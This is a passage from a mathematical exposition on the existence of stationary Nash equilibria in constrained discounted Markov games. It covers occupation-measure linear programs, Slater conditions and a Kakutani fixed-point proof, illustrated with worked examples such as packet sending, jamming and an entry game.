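Jaśkiewicz and Nowak complete their existence proof with this argument. They first find a stationary profile from which no player has a feasible and profitable stationary deviation. If a history-dependent deviation did better, there would be an equally good stationary one, which is a contradiction. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, also obtain equilibria in which no player can gain from a history-dependent deviation. In their games, payoffs add up without discounting until play reaches a set of states where no more payoffs occur.

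A check for profitable stationary deviations must include those that randomise. In the earlier example of waiting and dropping packets, suppose the game is certain to start in A. Always waiting breaks the delay limit, so no feasible stationary deviation that never randomises improves on always dropping. But waiting half the time is feasible and halves the loss.

Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025), in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games*, study games with a fixed number of stages in which a common random signal may coordinate the players. They show that randomised deviations that ignore the earlier history are as powerful as those that use it. Mixtures of deterministic deviations, where a player draws one at random before the start, are equally powerful. Deterministic deviations alone give a weaker notion of equilibrium.

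All of this relies on the opponents being stationary. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma there is only one state, and both players choose at every stage whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates at first and afterwards copies the player's previous action. Let the player's cost be 4 if both cooperate, 5 if both defect, 6 if only the player cooperates and 0 if only the player defects. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting meets the opposite action at every stage after the first, so its average cost is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. A stationary player who cooperates with probability x has an average cost of

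4x² + 6x(1 − x) + 5(1 − x)² = 3x² − 4x + 5.

The minimum cost over stationary strategies is 3⅔, at x = ⅔, so no stationary strategy does as well as alternating, which has cost 3. Cooperating with probability ½ at every stage has the same occupation measure as alternating, but its cost is 3¾. The averaged cost c_i^0(s, u_−i, a_i) does not exist here, because the opponent responds to an action one stage later.

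One remedy is to include the player's last action in the state. Tit-for-tat and alternating are then stationary strategies. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) similarly recasts a repeated game as a Markov game (another name for a stochastic game) to work with occupation measures. An opponent who can react to arbitrarily old actions may require infinitely many states.

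A stationary equilibrium can also be worse for everyone than an equilibrium with memory. In the prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use, two players who both play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium and get an average payoff of 0.6 each. The only stationary equilibrium of this one-state game is mutual defection, which gives each player 0.2.

### Equilibria as solutions of coupled programs

Let u be a stationary profile, and let z_i be player i's occupation measure when all players follow u. Then u is a constrained Nash equilibrium exactly when, for every player i, z_i solves the linear program whose coefficients come from u_−i.

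If u is an equilibrium, each z_i satisfies its balance equations and limits. Each z_i is also optimal, because the strategy computed from a feasible measure with a lower cost would be a feasible and profitable deviation. Conversely, if every z_i is optimal, then every player meets its limits. Any deviation that respects player i's limits, with or without memory, has a measure that is feasible in player i's program, so its cost is at least that of z_i. Hence u is an equilibrium.

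Altman and colleagues prove both directions of the equivalence for average costs when each player controls its own state process. They point out that the programs are therefore useful beyond proving existence, since every stationary constrained equilibrium arises from them. The equivalence also gives a way to test a proposed profile. One computes the averaged coefficients, solves one linear program per player and compares the optimal costs with the actual ones. Gemp and colleagues define the exploitability of a profile as the largest amount that any player could gain by deviating. If the profile is feasible, its exploitability is zero exactly when it is an equilibrium.

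Conversely, suppose measures z_1, …, z_n and strategies u_1, …, u_n satisfy z_i(s, a_i) = z_i(s) u_i(a_i | s), and each z_i solves the program for u_−i. Then u is an equilibrium. The total weight z_i(s) on each state s is the same for every player i, because all the measures describe the same state process.

Player 1's program requires player 2's strategy as well as the measure z_2. Suppose the game starts in state A, and player 1 stays there because player 2 would take an action in state B that is bad for player 1. The weight on B is zero, so z_2 does not determine player 2's behaviour in B. But player 1's program includes the option of moving to B, and the result of moving depends on that behaviour. If η gives every state positive probability, as Jaśkiewicz and Nowak first assume, z_2 determines player 2's behaviour in every state.

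A deviation also has to hold the other players' strategies fixed, not their occupation measures. In the link example, suppose the rival always sends and player 1 switches from its best response to always sending. The weight on the busy state rises from 0.41 to 0.5, which changes the rival's occupation measure even though its strategy stays the same. Gemp and colleagues similarly remark that if their games were treated as abstract economies of the kind Debreu studied, unilateral deviations written as occupation measures would have an unnatural interpretation.

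### Why the combined problem is non-linear

With two players, the flow into state s in player 1's balance equation is

α Σ_(s′,a_1,a_2) p(s | s′, a_1, a_2) u_2(a_2 | s′) z_1(s′, a_1).

If u_2 is given, this expression is linear in z_1. When we look for an equilibrium, u_2 is also unknown, so the expression contains products of unknowns. The averaged costs do too, and with n players up to n unknowns are multiplied together. Writing u_2 as z_2(s′, a_2)/z_2(s′) only replaces the products with ratios.

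The link example shows the effect if the rival has the same costs and the same delay limit as player 1. Whatever the rival does, a player's best response is to send whenever the link is clear and to use up its delay allowance when it is busy. Suppose player 1 sends on a busy link with probability x and the rival with probability y. Their delays are z(busy) x(1 + y) and z(busy) y(1 + x). Both must equal 0.1, so x = y. The balance equation gives z(busy) = 1/(3 − x), and the delay limit becomes

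x(1 + x)/(3 − x) = 0.1, or 10x² + 11x − 3 = 0.

The only positive solution is x = (√241 − 11)/20, or about 0.226, so the game has exactly one stationary equilibrium and its probabilities are irrational. A linear program with rational coefficients has a rational solution if its feasible set is non-empty and bounded, because the vertices of that set solve linear equations with rational coefficients. So no such program can have this equilibrium as its only solution, even though the numbers that define the game are all rational.

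The set of measures that the players can jointly produce need not be convex either. In their two-state game, Gemp and colleagues found two measures, each produced when both players use the same strategy, whose midpoint violates the balance equations.

One could instead use a single measure ρ(s, a) over states and the actions of all players together. Its balance equations are linear, but independent play requires ρ(s, a) to equal the weight on s times the product of the players' action probabilities, which is not a linear condition. The measure also includes the opponents' behaviour, which a single player cannot choose. Liu and colleagues faced this difficulty in their learning problem and added constraints that keep the opponents' strategies implied by the measure close to those the opponents actually use.

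Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, combined the players' linear programs and their duals into one optimisation problem for two special classes of constrained games. They wrote that no such formulation was known for constrained stochastic games in general. In one class, a single player controls all the transitions, so the other player's strategy does not appear in the balance equations. It still appears in the costs, and the combined problem is non-convex.

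## When best-response sets vary continuously: the Slater condition

The players' programs are coupled through products of unknowns, so linear programming alone cannot show that they have a joint solution. Kakutani's theorem can, provided that each player's best-response set is non-empty, convex and upper semicontinuous in the other players' strategies. Upper semicontinuity means that limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting strategies. The solution set of a linear program is always convex, but it need not be upper semicontinuous here, because the other players' strategies appear in the constraints and a small change in a constraint can greatly change the feasible set.

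### A solution that jumps

Consider maximising z over 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 subject to θz ≤ 0. For every θ > 0, the constraint forces z = 0. At θ = 0, the constraint has no effect and the solution is z = 1. So as θ falls to 0, the solutions stay at z = 0, which does not solve the problem at θ = 0.

At θ = 0, the feasible set grows from the single point 0 to the whole interval. In the terms of Debreu's theorem, it is upper but not lower semicontinuous, because z = 1 is feasible at θ = 0 but nothing near it is feasible for any θ > 0. Altman and colleagues, whose condition for preventing such jumps appears below, remark that upper semicontinuity of the solutions can fail in this setting even with a single player.

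With two players, the same jump can rule out a stationary equilibrium. Suppose that at every stage of a one-state game, a sender transmits with probability p and a jammer jams with probability q. The sender wants p to be as large as possible, but its limit on jammed transmissions is zero, so pq ≤ 0. The jammer has no limits. It gains 1 from each transmission it jams and loses ½ for each attempt, so it maximises q(p − ½). If q > 0, the sender must stay silent, and then the jammer does better with q = 0. If q = 0, the sender always transmits, and then the jammer should always jam. So no pair (p, q) is an equilibrium, although the sender can always meet its limit by staying silent.

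If the sender's limit rises from zero to some ε between 0 and ½, its best response becomes p = 1 for q ≤ ε and p = ε/q for larger q. This response is continuous in q, and the game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, p = ½ and q = 2ε. As ε tends to zero, the equilibrium tends to p = ½ and q = 0, where the sender would rather transmit all the time.

### Two forms of the condition

Raising the limit helped because it let the sender satisfy its constraint with room to spare. The strong Slater condition requires that every player can do this whatever strategies the others use. It has two forms, which differ in whether a player must know the others' strategies to find one that satisfies its constraint with room to spare.

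Altman and colleagues assume that there is a number δ > 0 and, for each player i, a single strategy v_i such that

C_i^k(u_−i, v_i) ≤ V_i^k − δ for k = 1, …, L and for all strategies u_−i of the others.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak assume only that, for each player i and each stationary u_−i, there is some strategy v_i with

C_i^k(u_−i, v_i) < V_i^k for k = 1, …, L.

The strategy v_i may depend on u_−i, and the condition does not require a common margin. This strategy may also depend on the history, but that makes no difference because a stationary strategy with the same occupation measure has the same costs.

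In the earlier example of two applications on one link, player 1 has a single safe strategy. If it never sends on a busy link, it has no delay whatever the rival does, so the margin is its whole allowance of 0.1. A mobile terminal with a limit on its own average power also has a safe strategy, because it can always transmit at low power.

A player may also have a safe reply to each opponent strategy but no single strategy that is safe against all of them. Suppose a courier delivers a daily parcel to a customer who is at the office with probability q and otherwise at home. The courier goes to the office with probability p and otherwise to the customer's home. The courier misses the customer at the office with probability q(1 − p) and at home with probability (1 − q)p, and each probability has a limit of 0.3. If the courier chooses p = q, both probabilities equal q(1 − q), which is at most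 ¼. But a customer who is always at the office requires p ≥ 0.7, and one who is always at home requires p ≤ 0.3. So the courier meets the condition of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak but not that of Altman and colleagues. The example needs two limits because, with one state, one opponent and one limit, the two conditions are equivalent by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Either form can be a strong assumption when the constraint depends mainly on what others do. Ni and colleagues give the example of road traffic, where the condition would require each vehicle to have a policy that guarantees it avoids collisions with all the others.

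### A uniform margin from compactness

In a finite discounted game, the weaker assumption of Jaśkiewicz and Nowak still implies a common margin because costs vary continuously with strategies. The contribution of the first m stages to each coordinate of an occupation measure is a polynomial in the players' action probabilities, and all later stages together have weight α^m. Polynomials therefore approximate the occupation measure to within α^m for all strategies at once, so it is continuous in the strategies. The discounted costs are continuous for the same reason.

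Let player i's best slack against u_−i be

S_i(u_−i) = max over v_i of min over k of { V_i^k − C_i^k(u_−i, v_i) },

where v_i runs over the stationary strategies. This is the largest margin by which the player can satisfy all its limits at once. The assumption makes it positive for every u_−i. It is also continuous, because it is the maximum of a continuous function over a compact set that doesn't depend on u_−i. The others' stationary strategies form a compact set too, so S_i has a smallest value, and that value is positive. The smallest of these values over all players is a margin δ > 0 that works for everyone.

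For the courier, the best slack is 0.3 − q(1 − q), which is smallest at q = ½, where it equals 0.05. Compactness gives a common margin here. It doesn't guarantee a single strategy that is safe against every opponent, but it does guarantee that finitely many safe strategies are enough, because each one stays safe against all opponents sufficiently close to the one it was chosen for, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the compact set. The courier needs only three, p = 0.28, 0.5 and 0.72.

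### Restoring feasibility by mixing

Let F_i(u_−i) be the set of player i's measures that satisfy the balance equations and the bounds when the others play u_−i. If the others' strategies u_−i^m converge to u_−i, the coefficients of all the constraints converge too. Any limit of measures feasible for u_−i^m is therefore feasible for u_−i, so F_i is upper semicontinuous, which is one half of continuity.

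Lower semicontinuity requires that, for any z in F_i(u_−i), there are measures in F_i(u_−i^m) that converge to z. Let v_i be the stationary strategy computed from z, and let z^m be the occupation measure of v_i when the others play u_−i^m. By continuity, z^m converges to z. It satisfies the balance equations for u_−i^m because it is an occupation measure against those strategies, but it may exceed some of the cost limits. Let h be the largest excess over any cost limit, or zero if there is none. As m grows, h tends to zero, because the costs of z^m converge to those of z, which are within the limits.

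Now let y^m be the occupation measure of a safe strategy against u_−i^m, with slack at least δ in every limit. Give y^m a share λ = h/(h + δ) and z^m the rest. The mixture satisfies the balance equations, because both measures do and the equations are linear. Its cost k is at most

(1 − λ)(V_i^k + h) + λ(V_i^k − δ) = V_i^k + (δh − hδ)/(h + δ) = V_i^k.

So the mixture is feasible. Since h tends to zero while δ stays fixed, the share λ also tends to zero, and the mixture converges to z. Therefore F_i is lower semicontinuous.

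Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also mix a measure that may exceed the limits with a safe one, in a more general setting where the costs, limits and initial distribution change along with the opponents' strategies. They have to mix the measures because mixing two strategies' action probabilities can produce a strategy that exceeds a limit both original strategies satisfy, as the earlier constraint xy ≤ ¼ showed.

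Suppose the rival on the shared link changes from always dropping its packets to sending with probability 0.1 in both states. Player 1's best response to the original rival was to always send on a clear link and to send on a busy link with probability 5/11, which gave a delay of exactly 0.1, the limit. If player 1 keeps this strategy, the weight on the busy state rises from 0.22 to 0.242 and the delay per packet sent there rises from 1 to 1.1. The total delay is then 0.121, which exceeds the limit by 0.021. Never sending on a busy link leaves slack of 0.1, so the mixture must give this safe measure a share of 0.021/0.121, or about 17 per cent. The strategy computed from the mixture sends on a busy link with probability 0.38 instead of 0.45. If the rival sends with probability 0.01, the share is only about 2 per cent.

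In this example the mixture is the new best response, because player 1 still always sends on a clear link and uses up its delay allowance. In general the mixture is feasible but need not be a best response. Its cost C_i^0 exceeds that of z^m by at most Rh/(h + δ), where R is the difference between the largest and smallest values of c_i^0. If δ is small compared with h, this bound is close to R, so a small change by the other players can still raise the cost a lot. For example, the sender from the first example, with limit ε, transmits all the time if q = ε but only half the time if q = 2ε.

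In the problem with θz ≤ 0, the choice z = 1 violates the constraint by θ, and no choice has any slack. The required share of the safe choice z = 0 is θ/(θ + 0) = 1 however small θ is, so z = 0 has to replace z = 1 completely.

### Berge's maximum theorem

Claude Berge's maximum theorem describes how best responses vary when the feasible sets vary continuously. Suppose one minimises a continuous cost over a non-empty compact feasible set, and both the cost and the set vary continuously with a parameter. Then the minimum cost is continuous in the parameter, and the set of minimisers is upper semicontinuous.

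The proof repeats the argument given for Debreu's theorem. A limit of best responses is feasible because F_i is upper semicontinuous. If some feasible measure had a lower cost than the limit, lower semicontinuity would give feasible measures near it with lower cost than the best responses late in the sequence, which is impossible. So the limit is a best response, and the minimum costs converge to its cost.

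Jaśkiewicz and Nowak apply Berge's theorem to feasible stationary strategies instead of measures. They show that the set of these strategies varies continuously with u_−i and conclude that the lowest cost does too. The result carries over to measures because they first assume that η gives every state positive probability, which ensures that if the measures converge, the strategies computed from them also converge.

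Best-response sets can still change abruptly under the Slater condition. If a player maximises θz over z in [0, 1], the solution jumps from 0 to 1 as θ increases through 0. This jump doesn't prevent the use of Kakutani's theorem, because the solution set at θ = 0 is the whole interval and contains the limits from both sides.

### The route through Dantzig, Folkman and Shapiro

Before turning to games, Shwartz and Altman (1991) studied how the optimal cost and policy change with the parameters when there is one decision-maker. They did this by relating several constrained problems with finitely many states and actions to one generic linear program. Their results cover discounted, average and finite-horizon costs.

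Their main tool, there and in the proof for games, is the 1967 theorem of Dantzig, Folkman and Shapiro, which does not involve the Slater condition. Its test for continuity uses the rank of a set of constraints, meaning the number of linearly independent rows of coefficients. In the version that Ni and colleagues apply, this set consists of the limiting program's equations and every inequality that holds with equality at all of that program's feasible points. If the rank of these constraints in the approximating programs is eventually no greater than in the limiting program, the feasible sets converge to the limiting feasible set, unless infinitely many of them are empty. When the feasible sets converge, limits of optimal solutions are optimal, as in Berge's theorem.

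The problem constrained by θz ≤ 0 fails this test. At θ = 0 the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, so it holds with equality at every feasible point, and its single coefficient has rank 0, whereas the rank is 1 for θ > 0.

Under the strong Slater condition, the rank test is easy to check if η gives every state positive probability. A safe measure satisfies every limit with strict inequality. Mixing in a small share of the occupation measure of a strategy that uses all actions gives every state-action pair positive weight and keeps the limits strict. The collection therefore contains only the balance equations. In the discounted case these are always linearly independent, so their rank cannot increase. If some state is unreachable against the limiting opponents, all its weights are zero at every feasible point, and the rank test can fail even though the feasible sets converge. The mixing argument covers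 such states unchanged.

However, the rank test covers some programs that the Slater condition excludes. Suppose a player's constraint forbids one action by giving it a cost of 1, giving every other action a cost of 0, and setting the limit at 0. No strategy has a cost below 0, so the constraint never has slack. But its coefficients do not depend on the opponents, and forbidding an action causes no jump.

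Multipliers give another way to see what the slack does. Wets, in *On the Continuity of the Value of a Linear Program*, reviewed sufficient conditions for the optimal value to be continuous when all coefficients can change, with the feasible sets of the program and its dual in the central role. In player i's program, the dual variables for the limits are the multipliers λ_k, which measure how much the optimal cost would fall per unit of extra allowance. An optimal measure z_i minimises C_i^0 + Σ λ_k C_i^k, and λ_k is positive only for limits that are tight. Comparing z_i with a safe measure y_i gives

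C_i^0(z_i) + Σ λ_k V_i^k ≤ C_i^0(y_i) + Σ λ_k (V_i^k − δ),

so the multipliers add up to at most R/δ. In the problem with θz ≤ 0, the multiplier is 1/θ, which grows without bound as θ tends to zero. If the limit is ε instead of 0, the multiplier never exceeds 1/ε.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz's *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* later introduced another method for studying how changes in the constraints affect the optimal cost and policy in discounted problems with one decision-maker. The method also applies to average and finite-horizon costs.

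### Feasible profiles but no equilibrium

One might hope to replace the Slater condition with the assumption that some profile satisfies everyone's constraints. A game with two players and two actions each, due to Ni and colleagues, shows that this is not enough. Let player 1 choose its first action with probability p and player 2 its first action with probability q. Both players receive a reward of 1 if player 1 chooses its first action and player 2 its second, so both want p(1 − q) to be large. Player 1 must keep pq at or above ½, and player 2 must keep p(1 − q) at or above ⅓. (As costs, these limits are −pq ≤ −½ and −p(1 − q) ≤ −⅓.)

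Feasible profiles exist; for example, p = 1 and q = 0.6 give probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Adding the two constraints shows that p ≥ 5/6 in every feasible profile. From any such profile, player 2 can lower q to 0, which raises its reward from p(1 − q) to p and still satisfies its own constraint. This makes pq = 0, which violates player 1's constraint, but a deviating player only has to satisfy its own constraint. Player 2 therefore has a profitable deviation from every feasible profile, so there is no equilibrium.

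Player 2's best response is q = 0 whenever p ≥ ⅓, and player 2 has no feasible choice otherwise. Player 1 has no feasible choice when q < ½, since pq cannot exceed q. Player 1's best-response set is therefore empty at q = 0, the only value player 2 ever chooses, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. In the jamming example, the sender always has a best response, but upper semicontinuity fails. Ni and colleagues prove that their game has no Nash equilibrium, and that it has no equilibrium even if a common random signal coordinates the players' actions.

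They describe the strong Slater condition as necessary when players have different constraints. The example shows that the existence theorem can fail without the condition, even if feasible profiles exist. But some games that violate the condition still have an equilibrium. For instance, if we keep both constraints and player 1's reward but make player 2 want pq to be large, the Slater condition still fails, because it involves only the constraints. Yet p = 1 and q = ⅔ is now an equilibrium, because player 2 cannot raise q without violating its own constraint and player 1 cannot raise p.

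Some constraints violate the Slater condition but never prevent an equilibrium, whatever the players' objectives. If each player's only constraint forbids one of its actions, and the player has other actions in every state, deleting the forbidden actions leaves a finite discounted game without constraints. This game has a stationary equilibrium by Fink's theorem.

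## The fixed-point proof for finite games

The best-response sets are convex and, under the Slater condition, upper semicontinuous, so Kakutani's theorem gives a stationary equilibrium. The proof below covers finite discounted games under this condition, which means that each player can strictly satisfy its constraints whatever stationary strategies the others use. At first, the proof also assumes that the initial distribution η gives every state positive probability. If η gives a state zero probability, an occupation measure may do the same, and then it does not determine the player's strategy in that state. Most of the difficulty in the finite case comes from such states.

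### The proof in seven steps

Let K_i be the set of player i's state-action pairs (s, a_i).

1. Choose the domain. Let D_i be the set of all probability measures z_i on K_i with z_i(s) ≥ (1 − α)η(s) for every state s. Each D_i is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a Euclidean space, and so is the product D of D_1, …, D_n.

2. Read off strategies. Given a profile of measures z = (z_1, …, z_n) in D, let u_i(a_i | s) = z_i(s, a_i)/z_i(s) for each player. The denominators are at least (1 − α)η(s) > 0, so u depends continuously on z. At this stage z_i can be any point of D_i, whether or not it is an occupation measure.

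3. Solve each player's linear program. Average player i's costs and transition probabilities over u_−i, and let O_i(u_−i) be the set of optimal solutions of the resulting program.

4. Collect the solution sets. Let B(z) be the product of O_1(u_−1), …, O_n(u_−n). Every solution satisfies the balance equations, in which the inflow from earlier stages is non-negative, so its weight on s is at least (1 − α)η(s). Therefore B(z) is a subset of D.

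5. Check Kakutani's hypotheses. B(z) is non-empty because the Slater condition gives each program a feasible point, and a linear function attains its minimum on a non-empty compact set. B(z) is convex because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set. For the closed graph, suppose that z^m tends to z, y^m tends to y, and each y^m lies in B(z^m). By step 2, the strategies read off z^m converge to those read off z. The upper semicontinuity of the best-response sets then implies that each y_i solves the program for u_−i, so y lies in B(z).

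6. Take a fixed point. By Kakutani's theorem, some z lies in B(z). Let u be the profile of strategies read off it. Each z_i satisfies the balance equations against u_−i, and u_i is the strategy computed from z_i. So z_i is player i's occupation measure when everyone plays u.

7. Show that u is an equilibrium. Each z_i solves the program for u_−i. By the earlier equivalence between equilibria and coupled programs, u is then a constrained Nash equilibrium, even against deviations with memory.

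The proof describes a player's behaviour by both measures and strategies, because the measures give the convex sets but the other players' linear programs depend on the player's strategy. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau split their map for absorbing games into the same two parts, a function from measures to strategies and a set-valued map from strategies back to measures. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) does this too, for games in which each player adds a separate term to the costs and transition probabilities. Both works start with initial distributions for which a measure determines the strategy.

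### Why the domain contains so many measures

Kakutani's theorem requires a fixed set that the map sends into itself. Fink used the set of stationary strategies, but with limits, the set of a player's best stationary strategies need not be convex. The set of player i's occupation measures isn't fixed because it depends on what the other players do, as the example of two applications on one link showed.

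Allowing every measure that player i can have against some strategies of the others gives a fixed set, the union of all these sets, but this union need not be convex. Suppose two players are in a room with a left and a right door, and they leave for good as soon as both choose the same door at the same stage. Let α = ½. If both always choose left, player 1's measure has weight ½ on being in the room and choosing left, and likewise for right. The midpoint of these two measures has weight ¼ on each choice, so its total weight on the room is still ½. To have this measure, player 1 would have to choose each door with probability ½. But if player 1 does so independently of player 2, they leave with probability ½ per stage whatever player 2 does, and the weight on the room is ⅔. Therefore no pair of independent strategies gives the midpoint.

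The set of all probability measures on K_i is convex and does not depend on the other players. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak report that Altman and Shwartz used this set for each player. Most of its points are not occupation measures, but the balance equations are constraints in each player's program, so every point in B(z) satisfies them. A fixed point z belongs to B(z), so it also satisfies them and therefore consists of occupation measures.

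The domain D_i in step 1 is this set without the measures that put too little weight on some state. Even if η is positive everywhere, the full set contains measures that put no weight on some state, and step 2 would then divide by zero. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use a smaller domain so that the construction also works with infinitely many states. They fill the gaps in the union by letting the players correlate their actions. In the room example, both players could use a common coin toss before each stage to decide which door to choose, which gives the missing midpoint. The measures that player i can have under all such correlated strategies form a compact convex set, and each of them has weight at least (1 − α)η(s) on every state s. The correlation is used only to define the domain, and the strategies obtained from the fixed point are independent.

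### When the players' measures agree

All players move through the same sequence of states, so in actual play their occupation measures have the same total weight on each state. The domain does not require this, but it holds at every fixed point because, by step 6, all the measures there describe play under the same profile u.

Elsewhere the weights can differ, because each program changes one player's strategy and keeps the others fixed. The shared link, with the same costs and delay limit for both applications, is an example. Suppose both initial measures have weight ½ on the busy state, where player 1 always sends and the rival always drops. Against these strategies, player 1's best response has weight 0.22 on the busy state, and the rival's has weight 0.41. If both switched to these best responses, the actual weight would be 0.37, which matches neither measure.

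The players' measures agreed before the map was applied but not afterwards, so we cannot restrict the domain to profiles whose measures agree on every state, even though those profiles form a convex set. In the game's only stationary equilibrium, both measures have weight 0.36 on the busy state.

### A reply that the measure does not determine

Now suppose η gives some states zero probability. The following entry game has no limits and only two decisions. Its payoffs are negated costs, given as discounted totals from the first stage. Player 1 either stays out, for a payoff of 1, or enters. Entering moves the game to an entry state, where player 2 either yields or fights. Yielding gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while fighting gives both 0. The game then moves to an end state, where nothing more happens. Player 2's payoff when player 1 stays out does not matter.

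Let x be the probability that player 1 enters, let y be the probability that player 2 yields, and let α = ½. The weight on the entry state is x/4, which player 2's measure divides into xy/4 for yielding and x(1 − y)/4 for fighting. If x > 0, dividing xy/4 by x/4 gives y. If x = 0, both weights are zero, so player 2's measure is the same for every y. But player 1 gets 2y if it enters, so it should enter if y > ½ and stay out if y < ½. Solving player 1's program therefore requires y, which player 2's measure does not determine when x = 0.

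A fixed convention for such states does not work in general. Suppose the convention is that player 2 fights whenever the entry state has no weight. Consider a sequence of measures under which player 2 yields in the entry state, while the weight on that state tends to zero. Player 1's best response to each measure is to enter, but its only best response to the limit is to stay out, so the graph is not closed. The opposite convention fails for a sequence under which player 2 fights.

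Jaśkiewicz and Nowak mention that Jorge Alvarez-Mena and Onésimo Hernández-Lerma earlier treated strategies as equivalent if they agree on a set of states with total initial probability one. In the entry game, the initial state alone has probability one, so yielding and fighting are equivalent for player 2 under that definition, even though they lead to different best responses for player 1.

### Allowing every reply

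Altman and colleagues instead make the strategy set-valued. If a measure has no weight on a state, they allow every probability distribution over the player's actions there. In the entry game, they then collect player 1's solutions over all y between 0 and 1. This gives a closed graph, since the replies in a convergent sequence have a limit point that is always allowed.

However, a union of convex solution sets need not be convex. In the entry game as described, the union is convex because it contains every mixture of entering and staying out. Now suppose that player 1 can also arm itself, and decides whether to do so in the entry state, at the same time as player 2 chooses its reply. An armed player 1 gets 1½ if player 2 fights and nothing if player 2 yields. An unarmed player 1 has the same payoffs as before. Entering armed is the best choice if y < ⅓, staying out if y is between ⅓ and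 ½, and entering unarmed if y > ½. The union contains the measures for entering armed and for entering unarmed, but not their midpoint, because no single y makes both optimal. The union therefore consists of two sides of a triangle, which is not a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

Other fixed-point theorems allow some non-convex sets. According to *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026), the existence proof of Gemp and colleagues uses a form of Debreu's 1952 theorem that only needs contractible sets, which can be shrunk continuously to a point. Two sides of a triangle, for example, form a set that is contractible but not convex.

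With three or more players, though, a fixed point of the set-valued map may not correspond to an equilibrium. Suppose players 1 and 2 each stay out or enter, and each gets 1 if both stay out. If at least one enters, player 3, who is indifferent, chooses which of them to favour. The favoured player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. When both stay out, player 3 never has to choose, so player 3's measure allows either choice. Staying out solves player 1's program if player 3 would favour player 2, and player 2's program if player 3 would favour player 1. The measures for this play are therefore a fixed point if each player's solutions are collected separately over all the replies that player 3's measure allows.

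But player 3 has only one strategy. If that strategy favours player 1 with probability p, player 1 gains by entering when 3p > 1, and player 2 gains by entering when 3(1 − p) > 1. For every p, at least one of these inequalities holds, so players 1 and 2 cannot both stay out in equilibrium. This cannot happen with two players, because each player's unused replies affect only one other program, and we can choose replies that make that program's solution optimal. Not every choice of replies gives an equilibrium, however. In the entry game, staying out is part of an equilibrium only if player 2 would fight with probability at least ½.

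These problems are less serious in the model Altman and colleagues used for their proof, where each player controls its own state process and costs are long-run averages. Once a player's measure satisfies its own balance equations, the player's behaviour in states to which the measure gives no weight affects neither the other players' average costs nor their transitions. In the entry game, by contrast, player 1's deviation leads player 2 into a state it would otherwise never reach.

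### Two accounts of the original proof

Published descriptions of Altman and Shwartz's proof for jointly controlled games differ on the domain of its fixed-point map. According to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, the domain is the product of the sets of all probability measures on the players' state-action pairs, and the balance equations are part of the map's definition. Ni and colleagues write that the map is over the entire policy space, which suggests that it acts on strategies.

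The account by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak seems more likely, because a map on strategies can have non-convex values, and Kakutani's theorem would then not apply. Ni and colleagues make their remark to contrast the proof with their own, which defines the map only on the measures of feasible policies, so they may mean only that Altman and Shwartz do not restrict the domain in this way. They also cite a proposition of Altman and Shwartz for the upper semicontinuity of the map from measures to strategies when any distribution is allowed in a state with no weight. A proof that works with measures needs such a result. The later paper by Altman and colleagues applies Kakutani's theorem to the product of all probability measures and also allows every distribution in states with no weight.

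If the original proof treats these states the same way, it needs a further argument for convexity when the players control the state jointly. Altman and colleagues do not discuss the convexity of the union in their version. The existence theorem doesn't depend on this point, because one can avoid states with no weight by changing the initial distribution slightly.

### Perturbing the initial distribution

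Jaśkiewicz and Nowak first prove existence for positive initial distributions and then extend the result to all others by a limiting argument. Let η̃ be a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly those states that η leaves out. For m = 1, 2, 3, …, let

η_m = (1 − 1/m) η + (1/m) η̃.

Every state now has positive initial probability, and η_m tends to η as m grows. The new initial states might make a player's cost limits impossible to meet, so Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also replace each limit V_i^k by (1 − 1/m)V_i^k + 1/√m. In a finite game the costs are bounded by some number C, so the added initial states contribute at most C/m to a discounted cost. This is less than 1/√m once m exceeds C². A strategy that was strictly within the old limits is then strictly within the new ones, so the Slater condition still holds.

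In a finite game one can also leave the limits unchanged and choose the perturbation small enough. Suppose a safe strategy has slack δ in a limit V, and no single-stage cost exceeds C. If the new initial states have total probability ε, the strategy's cost is at most (1 − ε)(V − δ) + εC. This is below V whenever

ε < δ/(C − V + δ).

On the shared link, the delay limit and the slack are both 0.1 and the largest delay is 2, so any ε below 0.05 is small enough.

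For each sufficiently large m, the seven steps give a stationary equilibrium u^m of the perturbed game. The stationary profiles form a compact set, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile u. It matters that the strategies converge, not just the measures, because the weight on a state may vanish in the limit, while the strategies still determine what each player would do there.

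We must still show that u is an equilibrium of the original game. For any strategies, moving a probability of 1/m from some initial states to others changes each discounted cost by at most 2C/m, where C now also bounds the absolute values of the costs. The discounted costs are also continuous in the strategies, so the costs of u^m in the perturbed games converge to the costs of u in the original game. The limits on the costs converge to their original values too, so u is feasible.

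Suppose that some player i had a feasible deviation v_i from u with a lower cost C_i^0. We may take v_i to be stationary, because the others' strategies are stationary. In the perturbed game, v_i might slightly violate a constraint when the others play u_−i^m. As in the proof of lower semicontinuity, mixing its occupation measure with a small share of a safe one makes it feasible again, and the required share tends to zero as m grows. The costs of the resulting deviations therefore tend to that of v_i. For large m, player i's cost would then be lower than under u_i^m, which contradicts the fact that u^m is an equilibrium. So u is a constrained equilibrium from η, and every finite discounted game that satisfies the Slater condition has one for any initial distribution.

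### Which equilibrium the limit selects

Suppose the entry game starts in the entry state and the end state with a small probability ε each. Player 2's measure now has weight at least ε/2 on the entry state, whatever player 1 does. Yielding gives player 2 more than fighting, so the only solution of player 2's linear program puts all of this weight on yielding. Player 1's best response is to enter, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. So "enter, yield" is the only equilibrium for every ε > 0, and it is also the limit of these equilibria as ε tends to zero.

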